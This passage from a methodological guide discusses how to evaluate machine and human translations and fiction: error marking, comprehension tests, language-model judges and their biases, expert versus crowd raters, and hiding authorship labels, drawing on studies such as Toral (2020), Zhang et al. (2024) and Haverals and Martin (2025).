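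4. Have them discuss the major errors on which they disagree, but keep their original marks.

The translators can mark the two versions side by side, as annotators did in one setting of *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025).

The professionals in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* spent a median of 6.3 minutes marking each version of a segment, and 8.9 minutes when the text was literary. The literary segments averaged about 40 words, so checking two versions of a 150-word passage would take just over an hour at that pace.

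Raters who hurry miss many errors. WMT's raters spent a median of 34 seconds per segment on the same material and marked an average of 0.65 errors, while the professionals marked 4.66. WMT's raters caught only 21% of the errors that the professionals marked. The professionals used a more detailed scheme, which may explain part of the gap. But a third group, who worked almost exactly as WMT's raters did but took about two and a half minutes per segment, marked 3.34 errors. There is no definitive list of the errors in a translation, so a higher count doesn't prove that every mark was right.

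A random sample can also miss rare errors. If the translators find no major error in 40 passages, the true rate could still be about 7%. Separately checking any passage where one version is much shorter than the other can help, and would have caught the missing scene in the TransAgents translation. These extra passages should not count towards the error rate, because the evaluator picked them for looking suspicious.

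Error marking works less well for judging literary quality. In *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?*, Zhang, Zhao and Eger (2024) had students mark errors in published human translations and machine translations of literary paragraphs. By these marks, nearly 60% of the human translations were no better than the machine ones. When students instead picked the best and worst of four or five versions, they favoured the human translation about 81% of the time. Zhang and colleagues assume the published translation is the best version, which is reasonable on average but not for every paragraph. An evaluator can therefore use error marks only to assess accuracy and let readers judge style.

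### Ask questions that the translation should answer

Another approach is to test whether people who read only the translation get the right facts from it. According to *Meta-Evaluation of Translation Evaluation Methods* (2016), the comprehension test in the ARPA evaluations had six questions with six possible answers each, including "none of above" and "cannot be determined".

For the train sentence, the questions might be "Did she catch the train?" and "On which days did it run?" Readers of D would get both wrong. If a shortened scene omits the answer to a question, its readers can choose "cannot be determined" instead of guessing.

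Someone who knows both languages should write the questions from the source, and a second bilingual person should answer them from the source to check that they are clear. A different group of readers should then answer the questions from each translation, because anyone who reads both can use one to answer questions about the other. A few people should also try the questions without reading any of the texts. If they do well, the questions are too easy to guess.

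The questions should come from the source text. Martindale and Carpuat also asked comprehension questions, but only to check that people were paying attention. For the misleading passage, they counted an answer as correct if it matched the mistranslation. That works for checking attention, but D would get full marks on a question scored that way.

This check needs a bilingual only briefly, and the people answering the questions need no special skill. It catches mistakes that change who did what, when or why, but misses changes of tone and anything the questions don't cover. Poor English also lowers the score. Martindale and Carpuat's clumsy passage was so hard to follow that half of the people who had answered every other question correctly got its question wrong. A low score can therefore mean the translation is wrong or just hard to understand, and someone must check the source to find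 out which.

Language models can now write and answer the questions. *AskQE* (2025) describes a method for people who cannot read one of the languages. The method was better than other automatic quality estimates at helping to decide whether to accept a translation. *Do LLMs Understand Your Translations?* (2025) applies the idea to whole paragraphs, using a model prompted to write varied questions that test accuracy. Automatic questions make it practical to cover many passages, but a model may misread the source when it writes them, so someone who reads both languages should check at least some of the questions and answers.

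### Use a language model that sees the source

A language model can also compare the translations with the source. Wu and colleagues call their version bilingual LLM preference. They gave GPT-4 the Chinese passage and two English translations, without saying which was the human translation, and asked it which was better. They ran every pair in both orders, since a model may favour whichever text comes first.

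Asking GPT-4 to compare the translations with access to the Chinese source costs little, but it is a doubtful check on accuracy. GPT-4 preferred TransAgents to the human reference 66.2% of the time, compared with 52.1% for readers who saw no Chinese. It favoured TransAgents even in the three genres where readers preferred the reference. Given TransAgents' omissions, one might have expected a judge with access to the Chinese to favour it less often than the readers did.

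TransAgents runs on a version of GPT-4, and the judge may have favoured writing like its own. When TransAgents was compared with plain GPT-4 Turbo, so that both translations came from the same family of models, the judge and the readers preferred it at almost the same rate, 55.9% and 55.6%. This is consistent with such a bias but doesn't prove it. Using a judge from a different developer reduces this risk.

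The question was also too broad. A model judge asked which translation is better can choose on style, just as a reader can. It is safer to ask the model to list differences in meaning and quote the source and the translation for each one. A bilingual reader can then quickly confirm or reject each difference.

GEMBA-MQM prompts a GPT model to mark errors as an MQM rater would. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, a GPT-4o version found 44% of the errors that the professionals had marked, twice the share that WMT's hurried raters found. The comparison doesn't measure how often GEMBA-MQM marked errors that weren't there.

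Zhang and colleagues found that GEMBA-MQM favoured professional human translations of literature only 9.6% of the time, while professional translators' ratings favoured them 94.4% of the time. They say it focuses on accuracy errors and does poorly at distinguishing good human translations from literal machine ones. Newer models may do better, but Ferstler and colleagues used a more recent model as a judge, and it also favoured machine translations that readers liked less. Some machine translations may be more accurate, so these results don't rule out using a model to look for errors, but they are a good reason not to use one to decide which translation is better.

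A judge that is given the source may still make little use of it. Gain and colleagues tested this on COMET, an automatic measure that takes the source, the translation and a human reference. They scored 6,902 good translations, then replaced either the source or the reference with an unrelated sentence. The average score fell from 0.88 to 0.84 with the wrong source, and to 0.45 with the wrong reference. Two newer measures responded much more to the source than COMET did, but on average they still responded more to the reference.

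An evaluator can test a language-model judge in a similar way by pairing the two translations with the source of a different passage. If the judge doesn't report that both translations are badly wrong, it is not checking them against the source.

### When readers prefer the less accurate version

An accuracy check and a reader preference can both be sound and still point to different translations. The report should then give both results for the same passages, without merging them into one score. For example, an invented study might say:

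> Without seeing the source, readers preferred the model's version in 116 of 200 passages (58%). Two bilingual translators checked a random 40 of the 200 and found major accuracy errors in 12 of the model's versions and 4 of the human ones. Readers had preferred 7 of those 12 model versions.

From the last sentence, a publisher can learn that readers often liked the model's version even where it was wrong. The report should also print a few of the errors with the source and a literal translation, so that people can judge how serious the errors are. These results would justify the headline "Readers preferred the model's English" but not "The model translates better".

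If readers prefer the less accurate translation, the next step depends on the text. For a medicine leaflet, the more accurate translation is better. For a novel, a translator could correct the errors in the preferred version, and the evaluator could show the result to new readers. If they still prefer it, the publisher can use the corrected version. If they don't, the errors or omissions may have been part of the appeal, for example because the translator had cut a slow scene.

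Readers can also prefer a human translation that contains more accuracy errors than the machine translation, so the bilingual translators should check both equally carefully. A deliberate departure from the source, such as a joke replaced with one that works in English, is not necessarily a mistake. The translators should record it separately and explain why they think it was deliberate.

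## Choosing the raters: crowd workers, keen readers or experts

Bilingual translators catch errors that other readers can't, because they can read the source. But experts and non-experts also disagree when both groups can read the source, and when they judge fiction that has no source. Experts may notice faults that others miss, which would make non-experts a cheap but less reliable substitute. Or experts may want different things from a text, with each group reporting its own taste correctly. An evaluator needs to know which explanation is closer to the truth to decide whom to hire, and translation researchers have argued about it since 2018.

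### The 2018 claim of human parity

In 2018, Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced that their system had reached "human parity" in translating Chinese news into English. They meant that bilingual crowd workers' scores for its translations did not differ significantly from their scores for professional ones. The workers saw sentences in random order and scored each translation from 0 to 100.

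Crowd workers were a normal choice. Läubli and colleagues recount that a 2009 study found bilingual crowd workers' pooled judgements very similar to those of machine-translation developers. But that study used much weaker systems, and developers are not usually translators. People who can spot a garbled sentence may still be unable to tell which of two good translations is slightly better.

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, had five people rank three of the English translations in Microsoft's data: the professional translator's, Microsoft's and Google's. Two were professional translators, and the other three were language technology researchers who were native speakers of Chinese with advanced English and no translation qualification. All five saw each Chinese sentence with the sentences around it, worked through each article in order and could declare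 ties.

Toral and colleagues converted the rankings into scores with TrueSkill, a method that estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses. For the 299 sentences originally written in Chinese, the human version scored 2.25 and Microsoft's 1.20 when translators did the ranking, a significant difference. When researchers did the ranking, the scores were 1.32 and 0.94, and the difference was not significant. The translators also agreed with each other more, with a kappa of 0.25 compared with 0.13 for the researchers.

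Both groups put the human translation first, but the researchers separated the two versions less clearly. A difference that falls short of significance doesn't show that two translations are equally good. With five raters, one or two unusual people could also account for much of the difference between the groups. English was a second language for all three researchers, while one of the translators was a native speaker, so the groups differed in more than their training.

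The parity claim had other weaknesses besides the choice of raters. Half of the Chinese test sentences were themselves translations from English, and on those Microsoft's system scored slightly higher than the human translation. The raters also saw sentences in isolation. Even the professionals in Läubli and colleagues' adequacy comparison had no significant preference when they judged single sentences, so hiring professionals would not necessarily have overturned the claim.

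The best evidence that the translators had noticed something real is a count of errors. One of Läubli's co-authors, who is bilingual, checked 150 sentences without knowing which version was which. The machine's translation had at least one error in 118 of them and the human's in 81. The machine used a wrong word in 85 sentences, against 51 for the human, and put words in the wrong order in 17, against 1. One person with a stake in the argument made the count, but it doesn't depend on which English version anyone enjoyed more. Läubli and colleagues recommended professional translators for any test of human parity.

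### A gap that comes and goes

The WMT contest fixed some of these problems in 2019 but kept using crowd workers and researchers as raters. Its results led to new claims that machines had equalled or beaten human translators. Toral (2020) rechecked those claims in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, using both translators and non-translators as raters. This time the non-translators were native speakers of the language they were judging and had an advanced command of the source language.

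| Translation | Translators chose human / machine | Non-translators chose human / machine |
|---|---|---|
| English to German | 37% / 35% | 37% / 42% |
| English to Russian | 42% / 34% | 46% / 36% |
| German to English | 46% / 34% and 57% / 35% (two people) | 19% / 66% (one person) |

The remaining answers were ties. For Russian, both groups significantly preferred the human version, and the level of agreement within each group was the same. For German, neither group had a significant preference. The groups clearly differed only for English, where the non-translator group was a single person.

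One of the two human translations into English was much closer in wording to the machine's than the other was. The non-translator liked the machine's version best, the similar human version next and the more distinctive human version least. The translators preferred the distinctive version to the other two. This may be a difference between people who like a conventional, literal translation and people who appreciate a freer one, but one reader's choices can't establish that.

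An evaluator therefore can't assume that non-experts will underrate human translations, or correct for it by adding a fixed amount. The size of the gap depends on the language and the systems, and perhaps on which faults the machine makes, since any native speaker can spot a broken sentence.

### Professionals and crowd workers on the same scale

Professionals who re-evaluated the 2020 contest by marking errors reversed the crowd workers' verdict, but the two groups had used different methods. Freitag and colleagues also ran a more controlled comparison, in which professional translators and a new set of crowd workers scored the same translations on the same scale from 0 to 6, with the source and the whole document in view. Both groups scored each translation separately rather than choosing between two.

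For Chinese to English, the professionals ranked the two human translations first and second of ten, with averages of 4.34 and 4.29. The best machine translation averaged 4.03. The crowd workers ranked the same human translations second and seventh.

The ranks exaggerate the difference between the crowd workers and the professionals. The crowd workers' averages for the top seven translations all lay between 5.03 and 5.11, so a tiny change in a translation's average could have moved it several places. Each segment also had three ratings from professionals but only one from a crowd worker. Part of the difference may therefore be noise, and more crowd ratings might have lifted the second human translation.

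For English to German, the crowd workers agreed with the professionals that the two ordinary human translations were the best. But the professionals rated the top human translation 1.21 points above the best machine translation, and the crowd workers rated it only 0.20 above. Noise is a poor explanation for the smaller gap, because random error makes averages less stable but doesn't systematically shrink the distance between them. The crowd workers must have missed some of the differences, cared less about them or given some scores without reading properly.

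The German test also included a third human translation, which linguists made by rewording an existing one as freely as they could. Professionals ranked it above every machine translation, while crowd workers ranked it fifth, just behind two machine translations. Freitag and colleagues think this suggests that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check. A rater who compares a translation with its source word by word may well mark down a correct one that has been rearranged.

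### What untrained raters miss

*Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026) tested untrained raters on much better machine translations, from the 2024 and 2025 contests. The test used 300 English passages, each with two Russian versions. Professional linguists marked the errors and their severity, and so did native Russian speakers with certified advanced English but no training in translation. Both groups followed the same instructions.

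The marked errors give each version a score, and the version with the better score wins the pair. The team compared each kind of rater with two of the professionals. The remaining professional picked the same winner as those two in 75% of pairs. Untrained raters did so in 68% of pairs when they saw the two versions side by side, and in 65% when they saw one at a time.

The untrained raters overlooked more errors than another professional did, but they didn't raise more false alarms. Working side by side, they found 39% of the errors that the professionals had marked, while the other professional found 47%. Of the errors the untrained raters marked, 47% matched a professional's mark, compared with 44% for the other professional.

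These figures are slightly biased towards the professionals, because professionals set the standard and people with the same training may share habits. They also show how much professionals disagree, since each missed about half of what another had marked. Hiring professionals improves the judgements, but one professional's opinion is still weak evidence. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) likewise concludes that people struggle with fine-grained error marking, especially in languages with few resources.

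### Literary translation: students who could choose but not score

The literary test by Zhang and colleagues also lets us compare students with professional translators. The table shows how often each group preferred the published human translation to the best machine versions, averaged over the three language pairs both groups worked on.

| Raters and method | Human translation preferred |
|---|---|
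| Students marking errors | 47% |
| Students scoring from 0 to 6 | 48% |
| Students picking the best and worst version | 78% |
| Professionals scoring from 0 to 6 | 94% |

On the 0-to-6 scale, the professionals preferred the human translation almost twice as often as the students did. Over the whole test, they also scored human translations an average of 1.8 points above GPT-4o's, compared with only 0.4 points for the students.

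Students did better when they named the best version partly because two versions can get the same score, which Zhang and colleagues counted as a failure to prefer the human translation. A student who slightly preferred the human version might give both a 5, but would still choose it as the best. Some of what looks like a lack of expertise was therefore the result of a scale too coarse to record a slight preference. An evaluator who can't afford professionals can make up some of the difference by asking for choices instead of scores.

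The study had only four students and four professionals, with one or two people judging most language pairs, and the professionals saw only a sample of the translations. If the published translation is better, as the study assumes, the professionals judged more accurately. But they may also have preferred it because they and the published translator learned the same idea of what a literary translation should be. Professionals in the study said they sometimes leave something out or change a meaning on purpose to make the text work in its new language. Two raters can both fully understand a passage and still disagree about whether such a change is an error or a strength.

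### Trained writers and general readers on fiction

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports the largest direct comparison of the two kinds of reader. The researchers recruited 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes, who each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. For each of 50 authors, the writers had 20 sample excerpts, a description of the style and an outline of the passage's content.

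The team prompted three 2024 models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the same material. For 30 living authors, they also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on each author's complete works.

Readers saw one human passage and one machine passage without labels and chose the better written one. In separate trials they also saw the author's real passage and chose the imitation closer to it in style. Three of the trained writers and about twenty general readers judged each pair. The team recruited the general readers, who were college graduates born in the United States or Britain, through Prolific, a website for finding paid participants. In the study's 2026 revision, 28 trained writers and 516 general readers gave 10,920 judgements.

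These are the results for writing quality:

| Machine text | Readers | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Chose the machine text | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Trained writers | 0.13 (0.06–0.28) | about 27% | 0.41 |
| Prompted | General readers | 1.82 (1.53–2.15) | about 57% | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuned | Trained writers | 1.87 (1.16–3.02) | 58% | 0.67 |
| Fine-tuned | General readers | 5.42 (4.41–6.66) | 70% | 0.12 |

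The odds ratio here is the odds of choosing the machine text divided by the odds of choosing the human one, so 1 means no preference. It makes preferences look larger than most people would expect. If 70% of readers choose the machine text, the odds for it are 70 to 30, or 2.33, and the odds for the human text are 30 to 70, or 0.43. The odds ratio is therefore 5.4, although readers chose the machine text only 2.3 times as often as the human one.

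Chakrabarty and colleagues report the two percentages for the fine-tuned model; the two for prompted models are calculated from the odds ratios. They describe the trained writers' preference for human text over prompted text as six- to eight-fold, but when judging quality, these writers chose the human text about three times as often as the prompted text.

Trained writers clearly preferred the human passages to those from the prompted models, while general readers moderately preferred the models' passages. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the machine's passages, general readers more strongly. The fine-tuned model supplied only one passage per author, so the fine-tuning half of the experiment used just 30 machine texts.

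The trained judges had also written the human passages. None judged their own work, but they had all done the same exercise and came from similar programmes, so they may have favoured passages that handled it as they would have. They too preferred the fine-tuned model, so they weren't simply loyal to human writers. Still, a panel of editors or writers who had not taken part in the study would be a better test of expert opinion.

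### Why people can disagree and still have a clear preference

General readers' agreement on the fine-tuned model was close to chance, with a kappa of 0.12, but they chose the machine text 70% of the time, with a narrow interval around that figure.

Kappa measures how much readers agree beyond chance, so it can be 0 even when they clearly prefer one kind of text on average. Suppose every reader has a 70% chance of choosing the machine text on every pair, whatever the passages are like. Two readers will both choose it 49% of the time and both reject it 9% of the time, so they will agree on 58% of pairs. Chance predicts exactly that much agreement between people who choose the machine text 70% of the time, so kappa is 0. A few thousand votes would still be enough to distinguish the 70% from an even split.

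Readers can also agree with each other and still have no overall preference. If they all choose the same passage in every pair, but the machine's passage wins only half of the pairs, kappa is 1. The trained writers came closer to this with the fine-tuned model, agreeing fairly well on which passages were better and preferring the machine's a little more than half of the time.

Low agreement limits what an evaluator can say about particular texts. The general readers' votes support the claim that readers tended to prefer the fine-tuned passages, but a handful of those votes would be a poor guide to whether one passage was better than another. An evaluator also can't tell from low agreement alone why readers disagreed. They may have settled but different tastes, or they may not be paying attention.

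### Do experts see more, or want something else?

If non-experts were only less careful or less observant than experts, their votes should lean the same way but fall closer to 50%. The Chinese news translations fit this pattern, because both groups ranked the human version first and the translators did so by a wider margin.

Less effort by general readers cannot alone explain the results for the prompted fiction. They chose the machine text 57% of the time, while trained writers chose it 27% of the time. The trained writers may well have tried harder, since they earned $75 for ten judgements of quality and the general readers earned about $15 an hour. But less effort could only have moved the general readers' choices towards an even split, not past it, so they must have liked something that the trained writers ignored or disliked.

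Readers and experts can still vote for different texts because the readers failed to notice something. Readers who choose the smooth but wrong translation about the night train, for example, would presumably change their minds if they knew about the error. The two groups have different preferences only if readers would keep their choice after learning what the expert knows.

For translation, much of the evidence suggests that experts notice more errors. The error count in the Chinese news test supported the translators' judgments. The untrained Russian raters missed mistakes that professionals found, and a mistake such as a reversed fact is still a fault when readers miss it.

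In fiction, the trained writers also responded to real features of the text. Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text, identified 97% of the prompted passages as machine-written and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted passages, trained writers tended to reject those with high Pangram scores, while general readers' choices were much less related to the scores. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that clichés account for about 16% of the link between Pangram's scores and the trained writers' choices.

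Readers also judged style, with the real passage in front of them. With prompted models, general readers split almost evenly, while trained writers favoured the human imitation about 71% of the time. With the fine-tuned model, both groups favoured the machine's imitation, general readers 80% of the time and trained writers 74%. General readers could apparently recognise a close imitation of the style but not a faint one.

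But readers can notice a cliché without minding it. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) examined the reasons that the same trained writers and 131 general readers gave for their choices. General readers praised passages that flowed, were well organised or were easy to follow. Trained writers wrote longer explanations, quoted more lines and talked about voice, imagery and what a character's thoughts revealed. One general reader complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for long sentences. That complaint would be a mistake in a judgement of how well the passage matched Wallace's style, but not in a report of what the reader enjoys.

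The trained writers did not always apply their own standards either. Chakrabarty and Dhillon later interviewed 21 of them and told them which of their preferred passages a machine had written. One admitted looking mainly for readability and worried that they had chosen the easier passage over the more original one. Several lost confidence in their judgement.

In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) argue more broadly that differences in readers' taste explain why studies of machine-written stories conflict. They combined five datasets, containing 1,471 stories and 101 readers in total, and measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, range of vocabulary and changes of mood. For each reader, they trained a model to predict which of two stories that reader would rate higher, and recorded which features helped most with the prediction.

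The readers fell into two groups. One group, which included most general readers, gave the most weight to sentence structure, vocabulary and ease of reading. The other, which included most critics and professional writers, gave more weight to variety of theme, rhythm and mood. Literature students were split between the two.

This result is weaker than it looks, because the general readers and the critics read different stories. The general readers judged short pieces by average writers and machines, while the critics judged machine texts alongside film synopses by a prize-winning novelist and stories from *The New Yorker*. A feature can help predict someone's choices only if the stories they read differ in it, so the two groups may differ partly because they read different kinds of story. Marco and colleagues say that their data can't show what causes a preference. The study by Chakrabarty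 and colleagues is better evidence of a difference in taste, because both groups judged the same pairs.

Experts' higher agreement with one another is only weak evidence that they are more accurate. Writers who attended similar programmes may agree because they can all see the same flaw, or because they learned to like the same things.

A more direct test would be to let general readers vote, point out the fault that experts found, and let them vote again. Readers who switch had probably missed the fault, while those who don't probably don't mind it. Some people will switch just to please the researcher, so a control group should get an equally confident comment about a trivial feature. None of these studies did this with paired texts. For now, the most reasonable view is that expertise in translation is largely a matter of noticing more, and that in fiction a good part of it is taste.

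### Matching the raters to the claim

The raters should be people whose opinions would make the claim true. If a publisher wants to say that fantasy readers prefer its new translation, it should ask fantasy readers, because a professor of translation can't overrule them about what they prefer.

| Claim | Suitable raters |
|---|---|
| "Readers of this genre prefer it" | People who regularly read the genre |
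| "The public prefers it" | A broad sample of the public |
| "Professionals think it is better" | Several working professionals who wrote none of the texts |
| "It is as good as a professional translation" | Professional translators who can see the source |
| "It is faithful to the original" | Bilingual translators who mark errors |
| "The answer is correct" | Specialists in the subject |

Crowd workers don't fit neatly into any of these rows. They are members of the public, but they may have no interest in the genre and are not a random sample of any population. The avid readers in LAIT were a better match for a claim about people who buy novels, though fifteen people can't represent all novel buyers. An evaluator who can afford only crowd workers should call them crowd workers in the headline result, not "readers" or "human experts".

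Expertise also needs checking. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested whether people could tell if "they" in a sentence meant one person or several. Prolific workers who had declared expertise in the English language were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for those who had not. Local students who had relevant training but were not native speakers scored 80.8%. The paper suggests that Prolific's description of the category had not made clear what kind of expertise it meant. Asking for a qualification or published work, and setting a short test with known answers, is safer than relying on workers' own claims of expertise.

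When a claim needs both kinds of rater, the evaluator should report their results separately. In the fiction study, each prompted pair had three votes on quality from trained writers and nineteen from general readers. Pooling the votes would have given the machine text a slight lead, at about 53%, even though the writers mostly rejected it and the general readers favored it by a somewhat larger margin.

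Experts cost more, but as with the accuracy check, they need to judge only a random sample of the passages. If readers and experts prefer different versions, the experts should say which of their objections are about errors and which are about style.

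## Hiding where each text came from

Any rater may judge a text differently if they believe a machine wrote it. Raj, Berg and Seamans report 16 experiments on this, with 27,491 people in total, in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*. In the first five, according to PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, everyone read poems or stories by ChatGPT, but the researchers told some people a human had written them. Readers gave lower ratings when they thought the writer was a machine. This held for poetry and prose, and for stories about people, animals and robots.

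The size of the penalty varies, however. In two experiments by Messingschlager and Appel (2022), readers became less absorbed in contemporary fiction when they thought an AI had written it, but the label made no difference when the story was science fiction. It is therefore better to hide the labels than to show them and subtract a fixed amount for prejudice.

### What gives a text away

Leaving out the names is the easy part. Raters can also learn or guess the source from several other things on the screen:

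| What raters might notice | What to do |
|---|---|
| Labels such as "reference" or "system 2" | Call the texts A and B, and decide at random for each pair which one is A |
| File names or web addresses, such as "gpt_chapter2" | Replace them with random codes |
| The model's own remarks, such as "Here is the rewritten version" | Delete them |
| Footnotes and translator's notes | Delete them from both versions, unless they are part of what raters judge |
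| Different styles of quotation mark, apostrophe or ellipsis | Convert both texts to one style |
| Headings, bullet points, bold type or scene breaks | Make them match only if layout is not part of what raters judge |
| A study title or instructions that mention AI | Describe only the task, for example "Compare two versions of a passage" |

If A is always the human version, a rater who recognises it once knows the answer for every other pair.

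For LAIT, Ferstler and colleagues removed notes and footnotes and had the reading software show quotation marks, apostrophes and ellipses in one style. Dashes still influenced readers' guesses. One reader preferred the human translation of a novel but thought it was the machine's because of its em dashes, which many people regard as a sign of AI writing. Layout was a more reliable clue. Of the reasons readers gave for their guesses, those about scene dividers and paragraph breaks were most strongly associated with guessing correctly.

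Before the study starts, an evaluator can look for such clues by replacing every letter in both texts with an x, so that only the punctuation and layout remain. If colleagues can still tell which texts a human wrote and which a machine wrote, raters probably can too.

When layout is part of a text's quality, making the texts match removes some of that quality. Numbered steps can make a chatbot's instructions easier to follow, and turning them into a paragraph would take away that advantage. In a novel, a missing scene break can leave the reader unsure where a conversation is taking place. Dashes are harder to decide about, because a writer may use them for rhythm. A reasonable rule is to standardise whatever a publisher's house style would change, such as the shape of quotation marks, and to leave what the writer or translator chose. If it isn't clear whether a feature is a matter of house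 style or a deliberate choice, the evaluator can show half the raters the original layout and the other half the standardised one. The difference between the two win rates then shows how much the layout contributed.

The evaluator should also hide the purpose of the study, because people who know that one of the texts is by a machine may try to spot it instead of reading. Ferstler and colleagues did not say which translation was which, but they asked about AI use in a survey at the start, and after the first version they asked whether a person or a machine had translated it, so readers could tell that the study was about AI. An evaluator can leave AI out of the instructions without lying about it, and explain everything at the end.

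### True labels, swapped labels and no labels

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, measured how much authorship labels affect people's choices between two texts. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a French book from 1947 that retells a trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. They took 30 of these versions from Barbara Wright's English translation. For each, they gave GPT-4 the plainest version of the story and a short instruction, such as to rewrite it as science fiction.

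Haverals and Martin recruited 580 people through Prolific and kept 556, after excluding 22 who failed attention checks and two who ran out of time. Each person saw five pairs of passages and chose the one in each pair that better matched the named style. People were randomly assigned to three groups. The first saw only the letters A and B, and nothing in the task mentioned AI. The second saw the true labels, "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". The third saw these labels swapped between the two passages.

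| Labels | People | Chose GPT-4's passage | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 186 | 55.3% | 52.1–58.5% |
| True | 185 | 47.8% | 44.6–51.0% |
| Swapped | 185 | 61.5% | 58.4–64.6% |

Swapping the labels isolates the effect of what readers believe about a passage's source. When every label is true, GPT-4's passage always carries GPT-4's label, so a vote against it could reflect either the writing or the name. Comparing true labels with no labels helps, but readers without labels may have had their own suspicions, which nobody asked about, and they also took longer to decide, at 116 seconds compared with about 90. The groups with true and swapped labels differed only in which label went with which passage, so the gap of 13.7 percentage points between them must come from the labels.

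On average, the two labelled groups chose GPT-4's passage about 55% of the time, almost exactly as often as people who saw no labels. They chose whichever passage was labelled as human-written about 57% of the time. Across all 30 pairs, the label therefore influenced votes slightly more than the real author did.

The published intervals are somewhat too narrow because they treat each person's five choices as independent. But the gap is large enough that it would still be significant even if each person's five choices counted as one.

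Some of the 13.7-point gap may reflect respect for Queneau, because the human label named him, a celebrated author, and said "written" where the other label said "generated". Haverals and Martin tried the plainer labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", but only with language models as judges. They also asked which passage fitted a style, and a label might have a larger or smaller effect on which passage readers enjoy.

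Labels may have less influence where people can check the text themselves. One of Queneau's exercises avoids the letter "e", which any reader can look for. GPT-4's attempt used it nine times, and most people preferred the human version whether the labels were true or swapped. With true labels, 12 of 31 people chose GPT-4's passage, and with swapped labels, 6 of 33 did. The result makes sense, but two groups of about thirty people are too small to establish a rule.

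Language models used as judges need blinding even more than people do. Thirteen models chose GPT-4's passage 29.8% of the time with true labels and 64.1% with swapped ones, a gap of 34.3 points, and the plainer labels had a similar effect. For a passage in Cockney dialect, the models chose GPT-4's version 9 times out of 39 with true labels and 35 times out of 39 with swapped ones. Their explanations also changed to match the labels. One model dismissed GPT-4's passage as standard English with some slang under true labels, but found the same passage more natural under swapped ones. The evaluator should remove names, file names and system codes from the judge's prompt too.

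### The same method with ratings

In a 2026 study of short stories, Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University varied the stated author separately from the real one. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*, 1,682 adults each read one of six stories, three by human authors and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. The researchers told each reader, sometimes falsely, that a person or an AI had written the story, and asked how good and how absorbing it was.

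Readers rated ChatGPT's stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes* (2026). They also gave higher ratings to stories they believed a person had written, whoever the real author was. *Bot or not*, apparently an earlier version of the study with 1,498 people, reports the same two effects. The percentages are differences in average ratings, so they can't be compared with the 13.7 points in the Queneau experiment, which are based on choices.

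The effect of the label is better supported than the effect of the real author. Each story appeared under both labels, so differences between the stories cancel out. The effect of the real author depends on just three stories of each kind, and three better human stories might have reversed it.

Readers with a favourable view of AI rated stories with the AI label higher than sceptics did. Two panels can therefore disagree about a labelled text because one likes AI more.

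### Readers who are not told will guess

Hiding the labels doesn't stop readers from forming beliefs about where each text came from. Sears and Weisberg had another 905 people read one human story and one ChatGPT story on the same theme and say which was human. In one experiment 52% were right, and in another only about 40%, which is worse than chance. If that isn't a fluke, those readers noticed a difference between the stories but tended to take the ChatGPT story for the human one.

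Raters may also be able to tell the texts apart when only about 50% of their guesses are correct, if some recognise which text is which and others notice the difference but swap the two. *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?* (Farrell, 2026) cites earlier work in which as many readers swapped the human and machine texts as identified them correctly. To find raters who consistently swap the texts, an evaluator has to ask each rater about several pairs, because someone who gets ten out of ten wrong can tell the texts apart as well as someone who gets all ten right.

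In LAIT, readers guessed which translation was the machine's after reading thirty pages of each, and 17 of 30 guesses were right. This is close to chance, but thirty guesses are too few to show that the blinding worked. The 95% confidence interval for the readers' accuracy runs from 37% to 75%, so they may have been purely guessing or may have recognized the machine's version most of the time. The uncertainty may be even greater, because the thirty guesses came from fifteen people who guessed twice each. Estimating the accuracy to within five percentage points would take roughly 400 independent guesses.

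Readers' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they had guessed correctly. They were very or extremely confident in 20 of the guesses, and 8 of those were wrong. In the small test of translations into other languages, four of five readers identified the machine's version, and one Polish reader was certain after about a tenth of the text. Blinding that seems to work in English may fail for the same system in Polish.

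The guesses become more interesting next to the preferences:

| | Thought the human version was human | Thought the machine version was human |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the human version | 17 | 2 |
| Preferred the machine version | 0 | 11 |

In 28 of 30 comparisons, readers believed the version they preferred was the human translation. All 17 right guesses came from people who preferred the human translation. If every reader had named the version they liked less as the machine's, 19 guesses would have been right instead of 17. Ferstler and colleagues therefore learned very little from the guess question that they hadn't already learned from the preference question.

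### Did the guess cause the preference?

The pattern in the table has three possible explanations. Readers may have decided which translation was the machine's and then marked it down out of prejudice. It is just as plausible that readers who expect machines to translate badly attributed the version they disliked to the machine. Or one feature of the text may have caused both reactions, since a clumsy sentence can annoy a reader and also look like machine work.

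Evaluators can separate these explanations by assigning labels at random, but not by asking readers what they guessed, because the guesses weren't randomly assigned. The Queneau experiment shows that belief can change choices, because the evaluator used a coin flip to decide what each reader would believe before they chose.

It also gives a rough idea of how much belief might explain. With labels, people chose the passage they thought was human about 57% of the time, while LAIT's readers preferred the version they thought was human 93% of the time. If belief had the same influence in both studies, most of the link in LAIT must have come from the other two explanations. The comparison is loose, because readers may trust their own suspicion, formed over thirty pages, more than a researcher's label on a short passage.

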